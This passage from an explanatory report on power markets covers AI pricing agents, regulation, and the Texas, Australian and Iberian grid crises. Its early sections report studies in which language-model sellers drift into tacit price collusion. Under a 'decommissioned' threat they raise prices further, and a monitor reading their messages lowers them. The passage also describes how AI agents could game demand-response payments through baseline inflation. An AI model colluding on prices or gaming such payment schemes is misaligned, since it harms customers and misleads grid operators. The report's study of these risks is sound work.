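Tran and Yu trained small language models to set prices against different rivals to test how much the rivals matter. A model that trained against copies of itself learned a fixed markup close to the competitive level and ignored its rival. Against a program that copied its last price, the model learned to keep prices high but never to punish price cuts. Against a rival that undercut it, the model learned to match the cuts. When paired with their own copies, these matching agents earned as much as a cartel, but only four of nine training runs produced agents that made a 10 percent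 price cut unprofitable. The companies that build the training simulators may therefore influence prices as much as the owners who buy the software.

### Language models as bidders

A general-purpose language model doesn't need this training, because it can read a description of the market and propose a bid. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five such models sold metal to five others over 30 rounds of a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both submit prices. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to each seller and $100 to each buyer, so Agrawal and colleagues took $90 as the competitive price.

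| Condition for the sellers | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages allowed | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with a monitor reading them | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the "CEO" | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both monitor and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

The pressure was a note, of the kind a manager might write in a hurry, telling sellers that they would be "decommissioned" if they did not keep healthy profit margins. It raised the price far more than the ability to send messages did. It also mattered more than the monitor's warning that colluders would lose their trading licenses, which lowered the price when sellers were not under pressure but made almost no difference when they were.

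The choice of model mattered less. Sellers using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got an average of $91.44, and those using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got $88.63. The uncertainty ranges overlap and both models date from early 2025, so the difference is weak evidence about current models.

The sellers did not earn more from higher prices, because buyers could refuse. Judging from the averages, sellers made roughly 80 of the 150 possible sales when they couldn't send messages, 43 when they could, and 23 under pressure. Electricity customers hardly respond to price in the short run, so power sellers would lose far fewer sales by raising prices.

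*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated a local electricity market in which ten households with solar panels sold power to ten without. The utility bought any unsold power for 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and charged 20 cents to buyers who found no seller. Every household used GPT-5-mini to bid, and the model received the results of that household's last ten rounds.

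The language models traded well from the first day, while a simple learning program needed about 40 daily rounds to find workable bids. But over 100 rounds, the price between the language models rose from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end. A buyer's gain on each kilowatt-hour fell from 6 cents to 2. Sellers saw that their last offers had succeeded and asked for slightly more, and buyers kept accepting because 18 cents was still better than 20.

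Supply exactly matched demand in the simulation, so buyers needed all ten sellers, and any price between 10 and 20 cents would have cleared the market. Lotfi and colleagues take 15 cents as the equilibrium, which makes the price increase above it look like market power. The simple learning programs also settled above 15 cents, at about 16.5. Spare solar power, or a few buyers who held out, might have stopped the increase. The experiment shows a transfer from buyers to sellers but gives no evidence that sellers would have punished one who charged less.

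Tran and Yu looked for such punishment directly by running two copies of the same market and forcing a price cut in only one. Only one of nine language models that set prices without special training punished its rival. Most of the others reached high prices through crude habits, such as anchoring on the size of the numbers in the prompt. Most of the agents that wrote about starting price wars never started one. A regulator that read an agent's written reasoning could therefore mistake empty threats for evidence of a conspiracy.

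The remedy depends on which of these keeps prices high. If it is the threat of punishment for undercutting, a new competitor or better-hidden bids may bring them down. If the agents have misread the market, their owners have a reason to fix them, because a firm that undercuts such a rival can keep the gain.

### Earning more by wasting power first

An agent can also profit without raising the market price. Some grid operators pay customers to use less at busy times, and they measure the reduction against a baseline, an estimate of what the customer would otherwise have used. If the estimate comes from recent consumption, the customer can raise it by using more power beforehand, a practice called baseline inflation.

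Suppose a home normally uses 1 kilowatt-hour between 7 and 8 in the evening. The operator pays £1 for each kilowatt-hour saved, measured against a baseline of the home's use in the same hour on recent ordinary days. When the operator asks for a reduction, the home uses half a kilowatt-hour and earns 50p.

Now the home's software uses another 2 kilowatt-hours to charge a battery at 7 every ordinary evening, which raises the baseline to 3. When the operator asks, the home again uses half a kilowatt-hour but now earns £2.50. If charging in the evening costs 15p more per kilowatt-hour than charging at night, the trick costs 30p a day, so the home profits if the operator asks about once a week or more.

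If 100,000 homes did this, they would add 200 MW to demand at the hour when the grid is usually short of power. The operator would then pay them to remove 250 MW, most of which their own software had added. An agent whose only goal is to maximize payments could learn to do this by trial and error, without any household intending it, if it looks far enough ahead to connect tonight's charging with next week's payment.

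People did this before AI agents could. In 2013 Rumford Paper Company, which ran a mill in Maine, agreed to a $10 million penalty after FERC's enforcement staff found that the mill had turned down its own generator while its baseline was being set. The mill therefore drew more power from the grid than usual, and could later collect payments for returning to its normal use.

Lucy Yu, the British government's adviser on AI in clean energy, has warned that software could do the same in homes. Xinhua gives the title of her independent review, published in September 2026, as *The Grid We Need Now*. According to 凤凰网's *英国拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report, the review describes how algorithms could exploit Britain's Demand Flexibility Service. If the operator usually asks for reductions at 7 p.m., software could make heat pumps and batteries use more power at that hour on other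 days.

The review reportedly says that people already game the market and that AI could do so faster, continuously and on a large scale. It also reportedly urges regulators not to wait for the problem to surface, because by then it may be too late. The Chinese headline presents the problem as theft already under way, but the passages it relays describe a risk and name no company or amount of money.

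Yu's *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026) draws on more than 80 survey responses, four roundtables and over 40 expert interviews. This research was also better suited to finding risks than to proving actual cases. Showing that a household's software had misbehaved would require comparing the home's meter readings with those of similar homes outside the scheme.

The operator can make the trick less profitable without knowing which software a home uses. It can ask for reductions at less predictable times, though these are harder for honest customers to meet. It can also take a home's baseline from similar homes outside the scheme, but a household with a heat pump and a battery may have few close matches.

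### What the law can reach

Competition law deals easily with software that carries out an agreement between people. Bird & Bird's *Ofgem publishes customer-sharing competition infringement decision* describes a 2019 British case in which Ofgem, the energy regulator, fined two energy suppliers for agreeing not to target each other's customers. Ofgem also fined the company whose software helped them keep to the agreement.

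When agents learn to keep prices high, there is no agreement for regulators to find. According to 凤凰网, the British review describes such behavior as hard to detect and almost impossible to prosecute under existing competition law. The review calls for Ofgem and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to develop ways to monitor algorithms before collusion takes hold.

The CMA is more confident about its powers. Its *AI and collusion* (2026) accepts that advanced systems told to maximize profit may learn to coordinate without human intent. But it says that a market investigation may allow the CMA to remedy the harm without proving that the companies had any common understanding. The two views are compatible, since a market investigation can change how a market works without finding anyone guilty. But such an investigation is slow compared with software that can change its bids every few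 minutes.

The European Union's 2024 revision of REMIT, its regulation on energy-market integrity, puts duties on companies that let a program set the price, quantity or timing of orders with little or no human involvement. They must test and monitor their systems, set trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. They must also tell their national regulator and the EU energy agency, ACER, that they trade this way. The national regulator can demand a description of their strategies and settings.

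These duties make it easier to find out who uses such software, which outsiders cannot learn from the bids. But they are best suited to stopping unintended orders. An agent that had learned to keep prices high could be well tested, stay within its limits and send only orders its owner wanted. REMIT's general ban on manipulation would still apply, but the regulator would need to show more than a high price.

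Ofgem relies more on guidance. Its *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) says that rapid advances in AI have made governance and risk management more important. Ofgem has also consulted on assurance, the evidence a company should have that its AI works as intended. In its response, the consultancy Frontier Economics (2026) argues that companies using AI for higher-impact purposes should be able to explain which alternatives they considered, who gains and loses, and what evidence would make them intervene.

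Such a file would help with baseline inflation, because a company can check whether its software uses more power before a payment. It would help less with tacit collusion, which depends on how several companies' agents respond to each other. Each company could honestly report that its agent was only seeking profit. A regulator would need to test the agents together, perhaps in copies of a market like Tran and Yu's. Companies may be reluctant to hand over software that contains their trading strategies.

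The AEMC, which makes the rules for Australia's electricity market, has also looked at collusion between bidders. Its paper cites a study of credit cards in which price ceilings became focal points for tacit collusion. When a ceiling is above the normal price, sellers can settle on it without discussing it. Learning agents could do the same, since the ceiling is one of the few prices that every bidder knows in advance.

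There is also a good case for not restricting automated bidding. A battery that responds to every price can sell when power is scarce and charge when it is plentiful, which tends to reduce the price peaks that large sellers exploit. Software also lets the owner of one small battery compete with companies that can afford a trading floor. A rule that made automated bids expensive to justify would hurt small owners most and could reduce the number of sellers.

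That benefit shrinks if one supplier's software bids for many of the small batteries, because supposed competitors may then bid alike or share information through the supplier. Regulators could check for this by recording which company's software controls each battery's bids. They could then count all the batteries under one supplier as a single seller when they test whether the market can meet demand without that seller.

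Several US operators screen offers before the auction clears. This limits prices whether a high offer comes from collusion, a local monopoly or a badly trained agent, and the operator doesn't have to prove intent. But the reference level used to judge a battery's offer depends on expected later prices. If learning agents have already raised those expected prices, a high offer will look competitive.

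Britain has yet to choose among these approaches. The UK government set a deadline of 6 November 2026 for evidence on several questions, including whether market rules will stay robust when AI systems coordinate faster and on a larger scale. It plans to respond to Yu's review in an AI strategy for clean energy, which could lead to changes in legislation or regulation.

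## Price limits, reserves and the authority to override the market

Screening offers protects customers when the auction works but a seller or its software asks too much. It doesn't help when plants can't supply enough power at any price, or when the grid is in danger for a reason the auction ignores. Power markets have other safeguards for those cases:

| Safeguard | What triggers it | Who decides | Main cost |
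|---|---|---|---|
| Price cap | The price reaches a limit | Regulators, in advance | Plants with costs above the cap lose money by running |
| Reserves | Frequency drops, or the operator calls for them | Automatic controls or the operator | Payments in every hour, including quiet ones |
| Direct order to a plant | The operator expects a shortage or an unsafe flow | The operator | Compensation, and less reason for owners to offer power voluntarily |
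| Manual load shedding | Reserves run out | The operator, through local networks | Customers lose power |
| Automatic load shedding | Frequency falls to a preset level | Nobody at the time | Customers lose power without warning |
| Market suspension | The operator can't run the auction safely | Usually the operator | Prices stop guiding plants and customers |

A price cap exists because most customers can't refuse an unreasonable price. In theory it should equal the value of lost load, but most caps are far lower. A low cap limits what customers pay in a shortage, but it also makes it less profitable to own a plant that runs only in shortages.

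Manual load shedding is fairest when local networks can rotate it. If an operator has to cut a tenth of demand all day, each neighborhood can take a turn and lose power for about 2.4 hours. Relays at substations shed load automatically, too fast for anyone to arrange turns. Rooftop solar complicates load shedding because disconnecting a neighborhood that uses 10 megawatts (MW) while its roofs produce 12 MW deprives the grid of 2 MW.

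### Texas in February 2021

On 14 February 2021, as an arctic front reached Texas, demand rose to a winter record of 69,871 MW. Power stations then began failing faster than the grid operator, ERCOT, could replace them. The official inquiry, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), describes what followed. (NERC sets reliability standards for North American grids.)

ERCOT declared an emergency at 12:15 a.m. and called on customers who had agreed to cut their use. At 1:20 it ordered the first 1,000 MW of load shedding, and soon afterward another 1,000 MW, but plants kept failing and the frequency kept falling. If the frequency had stayed below a certain level for nine minutes, protective relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generators, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. The frequency stayed below that level for more than four minutes before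 ERCOT had cut enough demand to raise it.

Load shedding continued for nearly three days and peaked at 20,000 MW. For more than two of those days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was out of service, equal to almost half the record winter demand. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days in freezing weather. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

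FERC and NERC cite an estimate by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that the outages cost the Texas economy $80 billion to $130 billion. At Brattle's value of lost load, $35,000 per megawatt-hour, the loss would be $49 billion even if ERCOT had shed 20,000 MW for 70 hours. But Brattle's figure is for a one-hour outage, so it doesn't account for damage that only longer outages cause, such as burst water pipes.

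Across Texas and the neighboring states, frozen equipment caused 44 percent of the generator failures, and fuel problems, mostly a shortage of natural gas, caused 31 percent. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell to less than half of its January average as wells froze, lost power or were shut down to avoid damage.

Load shedding made the gas shortage worse because it cut off power to some of the gas facilities that supplied power stations. Local network operators also had trouble rotating the cuts while avoiding the lines reserved for automatic load shedding. Disconnecting those lines by hand would have left less demand for the automatic relays to cut in a second emergency.

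The failures were partly foreseeable. FERC and NERC had recommended winter preparations after a similar event in 2011, but 26 generating units in Texas still had no winter plan. About four in five of the failures caused by freezing happened at temperatures within the plants' own stated limits.

### What a price of $9,000 could do

Texas capped the price at $9,000 per megawatt-hour, and the market relied on prices near that level to signal a serious shortage. On 15 February, when millions of people had no power, the software was producing prices as low as about $1,200. Load shedding had cut these customers off, and the software left their unmet demand out of its calculation. The Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, ordered ERCOT to include that demand, which raised the price to the cap.

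The higher price gave factories a reason to stay closed and rewarded the power plants that were still running. But it couldn't thaw a frozen plant or reopen a gas well within hours. It also couldn't bring in much power, because ERCOT's connections to other grids could carry only slightly more than 1,000 MW, while MISO, the neighboring Midcontinent operator, imported nearly 13,000 MW at its peak. Most Texas households paid a fixed rate rather than the wholesale price. Customers of Griddy, a retailer that passed on the wholesale price, ran up bills of thousands of dollars in a few days.

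High prices can do more over several years, by persuading owners to protect their plants before the next storm. But owners already stood to miss out on prices of $9,000 before February 2021, and many had not prepared.

ERCOT stopped ordering load shedding shortly before midnight on 17 February but kept the price at $9,000 per MWh until 9 a.m. on 19 February, about 33 hours later. If demand averaged 50,000 MW, power for those hours would cost almost $15 billion at that price. The market monitor, Potomac Economics, estimated the overcharge at $16 billion and asked the commission to correct it. The monitor later explained that much less money would change hands, because many companies had both bought and sold power.

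ERCOT argued that the emergency was not over, and that a lower price might have led factories to resume using power too soon. The monitor replied that the commission had justified the price as a way to count demand from disconnected customers, and ERCOT was no longer disconnecting any. The monitor had the better argument about what the price should have been, but changing it afterward was harder to justify because companies had already acted on it. The commission refused to change it. A Texas appeals court ruled in 2023 that the commission had exceeded its authority by setting the price, but the state's Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024.

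Much of this dispute could have been avoided if the order had stated exactly when the price would return to normal. The commission has since lowered the cap to $5,000, and Texas now requires power stations and important gas facilities to prepare for winter.

### Australia's cap below the cost of fuel

In June 2022 a price cap in Australia's national electricity market was so low that some plants stopped offering power. The market had an ordinary cap of A$15,100 per megawatt-hour and a much lower one for long periods of high prices. According to *Australian electricity and gas markets* (2022), an update from the law firm Ashurst, the lower cap of A$300 applied once cumulative prices reached A$1,359,100.

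The market operator adds up a region's five-minute prices over the previous seven days and compares the total with the threshold. A week has 2,016 such prices, so they must average about A$674 to reach it. About seven and a half hours at the ordinary cap would also reach it, even if power were free for the rest of the week.

Fuel was expensive after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If gas costs A$40 per gigajoule and a plant burns 10 gigajoules to produce a megawatt-hour, its fuel costs A$400, so it loses A$100 on every megawatt-hour it sells at the A$300 cap. Owners with little coal or water left had another reason not to generate, since they could save it for a time when power might be worth more.

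AEMO, the system operator, noticed changes in bidding on 10 June as prices approached the threshold, according to its *June 2022 series of events and reports*. The lower cap took effect in Queensland on 12 June and soon afterward in New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia. Many plants were already out of service, winter demand was high, and wind and solar output was low. As owners withdrew capacity, AEMO had to order plants to run. The connection between Queensland and New South Wales exceeded its secure limits on 13 June, according to an AEMO statement quoted in WattClarity's *AEMO releases report on Market Suspension during June 2022* (2022).

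A plant that ran under one of these orders could receive more compensation than one that offered its power at the cap. Mondaq's *Unprecedented AEMO intervention in the NEM* describes concern that some owners were withdrawing capacity to receive an order, and a warning that doing so deliberately might break the market's rules. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) investigated and set out options for reform in its *June 2022 market events report* (2022). Motives are hard to prove because an owner facing a loss of A$100 per megawatt-hour has a reason to withdraw even without compensation.

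### Suspending and restarting the market

By 14 June AEMO was directing about 5,000 MW of generation. Its clearing software could only choose from the offers that owners had submitted, so staff had to fill the gaps by ordering individual plants to generate. On 15 June AEMO suspended the market in every region. Its chief executive, Daniel Westerman, said this would "simplify operations" (S&P Global, 2022). AEMO could then plan the use of all the plants together instead of waiting for each shortage to appear.

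Plants still received a price for their power during the suspension. AEMO's *Market suspension FAQs June 2022* (2022) explains that the price came from a schedule based on prices from four weeks earlier, with a maximum of A$300. Owners could claim compensation if the price didn't cover their costs.

The schedule also helped AEMO to end the suspension. Its lower prices replaced the very high ones in the seven-day total, which reduced the total and the need for the A$300 cap. AEMO let the market set prices again from 4 a.m. on 23 June, watched the results for more than a day and formally ended the suspension on 24 June.

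AEMO's incident report, *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022), records no loss of supply to customers, although the grid was in an insecure state for more than 30 minutes. The intervention worked by that measure, but it was possible only because most of the missing plants could still run, unlike the frozen plants in Texas.

The crisis began with high fuel costs and outages, which made power expensive that week. The cap then caused a shortage of offers. The Australian Energy Council's *AEMO Market Suspension Report* (2022) claims that the cap "greatly inflamed an already tight situation". The council represents power companies, which gain from higher caps, but AEMO also lists the caps among the causes.

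Australia's rule-maker, the AEMC, doubled the lower cap to A$600 later that year. The new cap would have covered the cost of fuel in the example, but a larger rise in gas prices could cause the same problem. A cap that followed the price of fuel would avoid this, but it would protect customers less when fuel is expensive.

### A blackout with plenty of power

The grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 because operators lost control of its voltage. Neither country was short of power. It was a sunny day, and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that growing renewable output had lowered day-ahead prices that morning and raised Spain's exports to as much as 5,000 MW.

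Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through the network. It depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the network and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Power lines supply reactive power when they are lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise at those times. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so operators need equipment in the right places to supply or absorb it.

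Energy auctions usually don't account for voltage control. The linear approximation in their clearing calculation assumes normal voltages. They pay only for megawatt-hours, so a plant that absorbs reactive power at the right moment earns nothing extra for it from the auction.

Spanish rules made the problem worse by requiring most wind and solar plants to keep reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. Suppose a solar plant produces 100 MW and absorbs 10 megavars of reactive power. If it cuts its output to 40 MW because the price has fallen, it absorbs only 4 megavars. Nearby lines also carry less power, so they supply more reactive power. Both changes raise the voltage, and the plant does not adjust its reactive power in response.

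### How the voltage escaped control

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarizes the final report by a panel of 49 European experts. In the half hour before the collapse, the grid had two episodes of oscillation in power and voltage. Operators calmed them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage.

From 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW and so absorbed less reactive power. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because the voltage was too high, which cut off 355 MW of generation. That generation had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The last connection to France failed 27 seconds after the transformer disconnected.

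Several things that might have stopped the rise were missing or too slow:

- Some large conventional plants were supposed to help control the voltage but absorbed less reactive power than required. ENTSO-E notes that they faced no economic consequence for this.
- Operators had to switch on shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.
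- Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt lines to reach 435 kilovolts, but some generators only had to stay connected up to that same level. Others disconnected even earlier than the rules allowed.

Automatic load shedding worked as designed but didn't help, because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage. More inertia would not have prevented the collapse either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that the Iberian grid would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia.

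The panel did not assign blame, and the companies involved still disagree about who was at fault. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the head of the large utilities' association blames Red Eléctrica, the Spanish system operator, for running the grid that day with the least conventional generation of any day that year. This can be true even though some conventional plants performed badly, since the operator could have scheduled more plants and those it did schedule could have performed better.

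The rules were also out of date. *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026), by CNMC, Spain's energy and competition regulator, maintains that the operator had tools for voltage control. But it also says that Red Eléctrica proposed new rules in July 2021 and the regulator approved a revision only in June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout. Vélez (2026), in *Gobierno, CNMC y Red Eléctrica suman decenas de medidas*, argues that the many rules adopted since then support the idea that there was a legal gap.

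### Paying for voltage control

Red Eléctrica responded immediately by ordering more gas plants to run, because they can adjust their reactive power continuously. This made the grid safer but raised costs, since those plants had not won in the energy auction.

The longer-term plan is to get the same service from wind and solar plants, whose electronics can adjust reactive power quickly. Since 17 March 2026, plants that pass a test can follow voltage instructions from Red Eléctrica in real time. They initially earned €1 for each megavar they supplied or absorbed for an hour. CNMC's *Resolución de 30 de junio de 2026* (2026) raised this to €2 because too few plants had qualified. It also set the penalty for failing to deliver at 1.2 times the payment.

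Solar plants can also help at night, but they have to buy power to run their equipment. For hours without production, the new rate is €5 plus 5.75 percent of the day-ahead price. At a price of €60 per megawatt-hour, a plant would receive €8.45. CNMC estimates that if 70 gigawatts (GW) of plants took part, the service could cost €145 million a year in such payments and another €69 million in fixed payments. Savings on gas plants should offset some of this.

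On 22 June 2026, 8 GW of renewable plants had qualified. By the end of October the total was 15 GW out of a possible 32.5 GW, according to *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026). Not every qualified plant provides the service all the time. Acosta also reports that Red Eléctrica has been scheduling fewer gas plants to control voltage, although the cost still depends heavily on the price of gas.

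Improvements to the auctions have added to the difficulty. In September 2025 Red Eléctrica warned CNMC about sudden voltage changes that it linked to abrupt changes in plants' schedules. Solar plants can change their output within seconds, and the switch to quarter-hour trading gave them more occasions to do so. Red Eléctrica also mentioned Spain's connection to the European balancing markets MARI and PICASSO. Shorter trading periods help match supply and demand more closely, but they can produce sharper steps in output.

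Spain now requires many plants to change their output gradually. CNMC approved temporary rules in October 2025, and CNMC (2026) said in January that it would review their replacements within a year. The government has also approved new grid equipment, including reactors and synchronous condensers, which are spinning machines that control voltage without generating power.

Recovery from a blackout has been practiced less. Several attempts to restart parts of Spain from local power stations failed, and those areas had to wait for power from neighboring areas. The expert panel wants realistic tests of such restarts every three years. In October 2026, CNMC warned that Spain had never fully tested its restoration process, according to *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026).

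### Scarcity prices or required capacity

Texas and the Australian national market relied mainly on high prices to pay for plants that run only in a shortage. Other markets, such as PJM, also require suppliers to pay for enough capacity in advance. Economists and regulators have disagreed for decades about which approach protects customers better.

Suppose it costs $100,000 a year to keep one megawatt of spare capacity ready, and its fuel costs $100 per megawatt-hour. If it runs only in shortages, it has to earn the whole $100,000 in those hours:

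| Source of income | What the owner needs each year |
|---|---|
| Scarcity prices with a $9,000 cap | About 11 hours of shortage |
| Scarcity prices with a $5,000 cap | About 20 hours of shortage |
| Capacity payment | About $274 a day, with or without a shortage |

Supporters of scarcity prices point out that only plants that deliver power in a shortage earn them. The same price applies to batteries and factories, and no official has to estimate how much each will contribute. Retailers can protect themselves by buying power in advance.

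Critics reply that an owner may wait many years for those 11 or 20 hours, and lenders may not be willing to wait that long. Investors must also believe that politicians will keep allowing high prices. Texas weakened that belief when it lowered its cap after the storm. However, keeping the price at $9,000 for 33 hours after load shedding had ended did not help public confidence in the original cap.

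A capacity requirement makes power plants' income steadier and lets regulators choose how much spare capacity the grid should have. Customers pay for that capacity even in years when nobody needs it, and regulators, like operators buying reserves, tend to require too much. Customers also pay plants to promise capacity that they may be unable to deliver. During a winter storm in December 2022, PJM lost about a quarter of its generating capacity to unplanned outages. It avoided load shedding, but many plants that had received capacity payments were not available.

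The February 2021 storm allows a rough comparison between Texas and two grid operators that it also hit, SPP and MISO, whose suppliers had to secure capacity in advance. Together, SPP and MISO shed at most 3,418 MW of load, while Texas shed 20,000 MW. This is only limited evidence for capacity requirements, because the cold was less severe in much of SPP and MISO's territory and they could import far more power. Their rules had not made plants better prepared. In SPP, 15 percent of generating units had no winter plan, compared with 7 percent in Texas.

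Australian officials published a proposal for a capacity market on 20 June 2022, while the spot market was still suspended. Energy ministers later chose a different scheme, in which the government guarantees part of the income of new renewable plants and batteries. More spare capacity would have helped that June, but owners would still have lost money by running gas plants at the A$300 cap. Requiring owners to offer their available plants, and promptly paying their fuel costs, would have addressed this problem more directly. In Spain, neither scarcity prices nor a general capacity requirement would have provided the voltage control that was missing.

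The choice between the two kinds of market mainly affects how many plants exist, and all three cases had enough plants on paper. After the Texas storm, FERC and NERC recommended binding rules that would make owners protect equipment against cold, train staff every year and correct the cause of any freezing failure. Either kind of market could adopt such rules, though they would cost money. FERC and NERC also recommended giving owners an opportunity to recover the cost of upgrading their plants.
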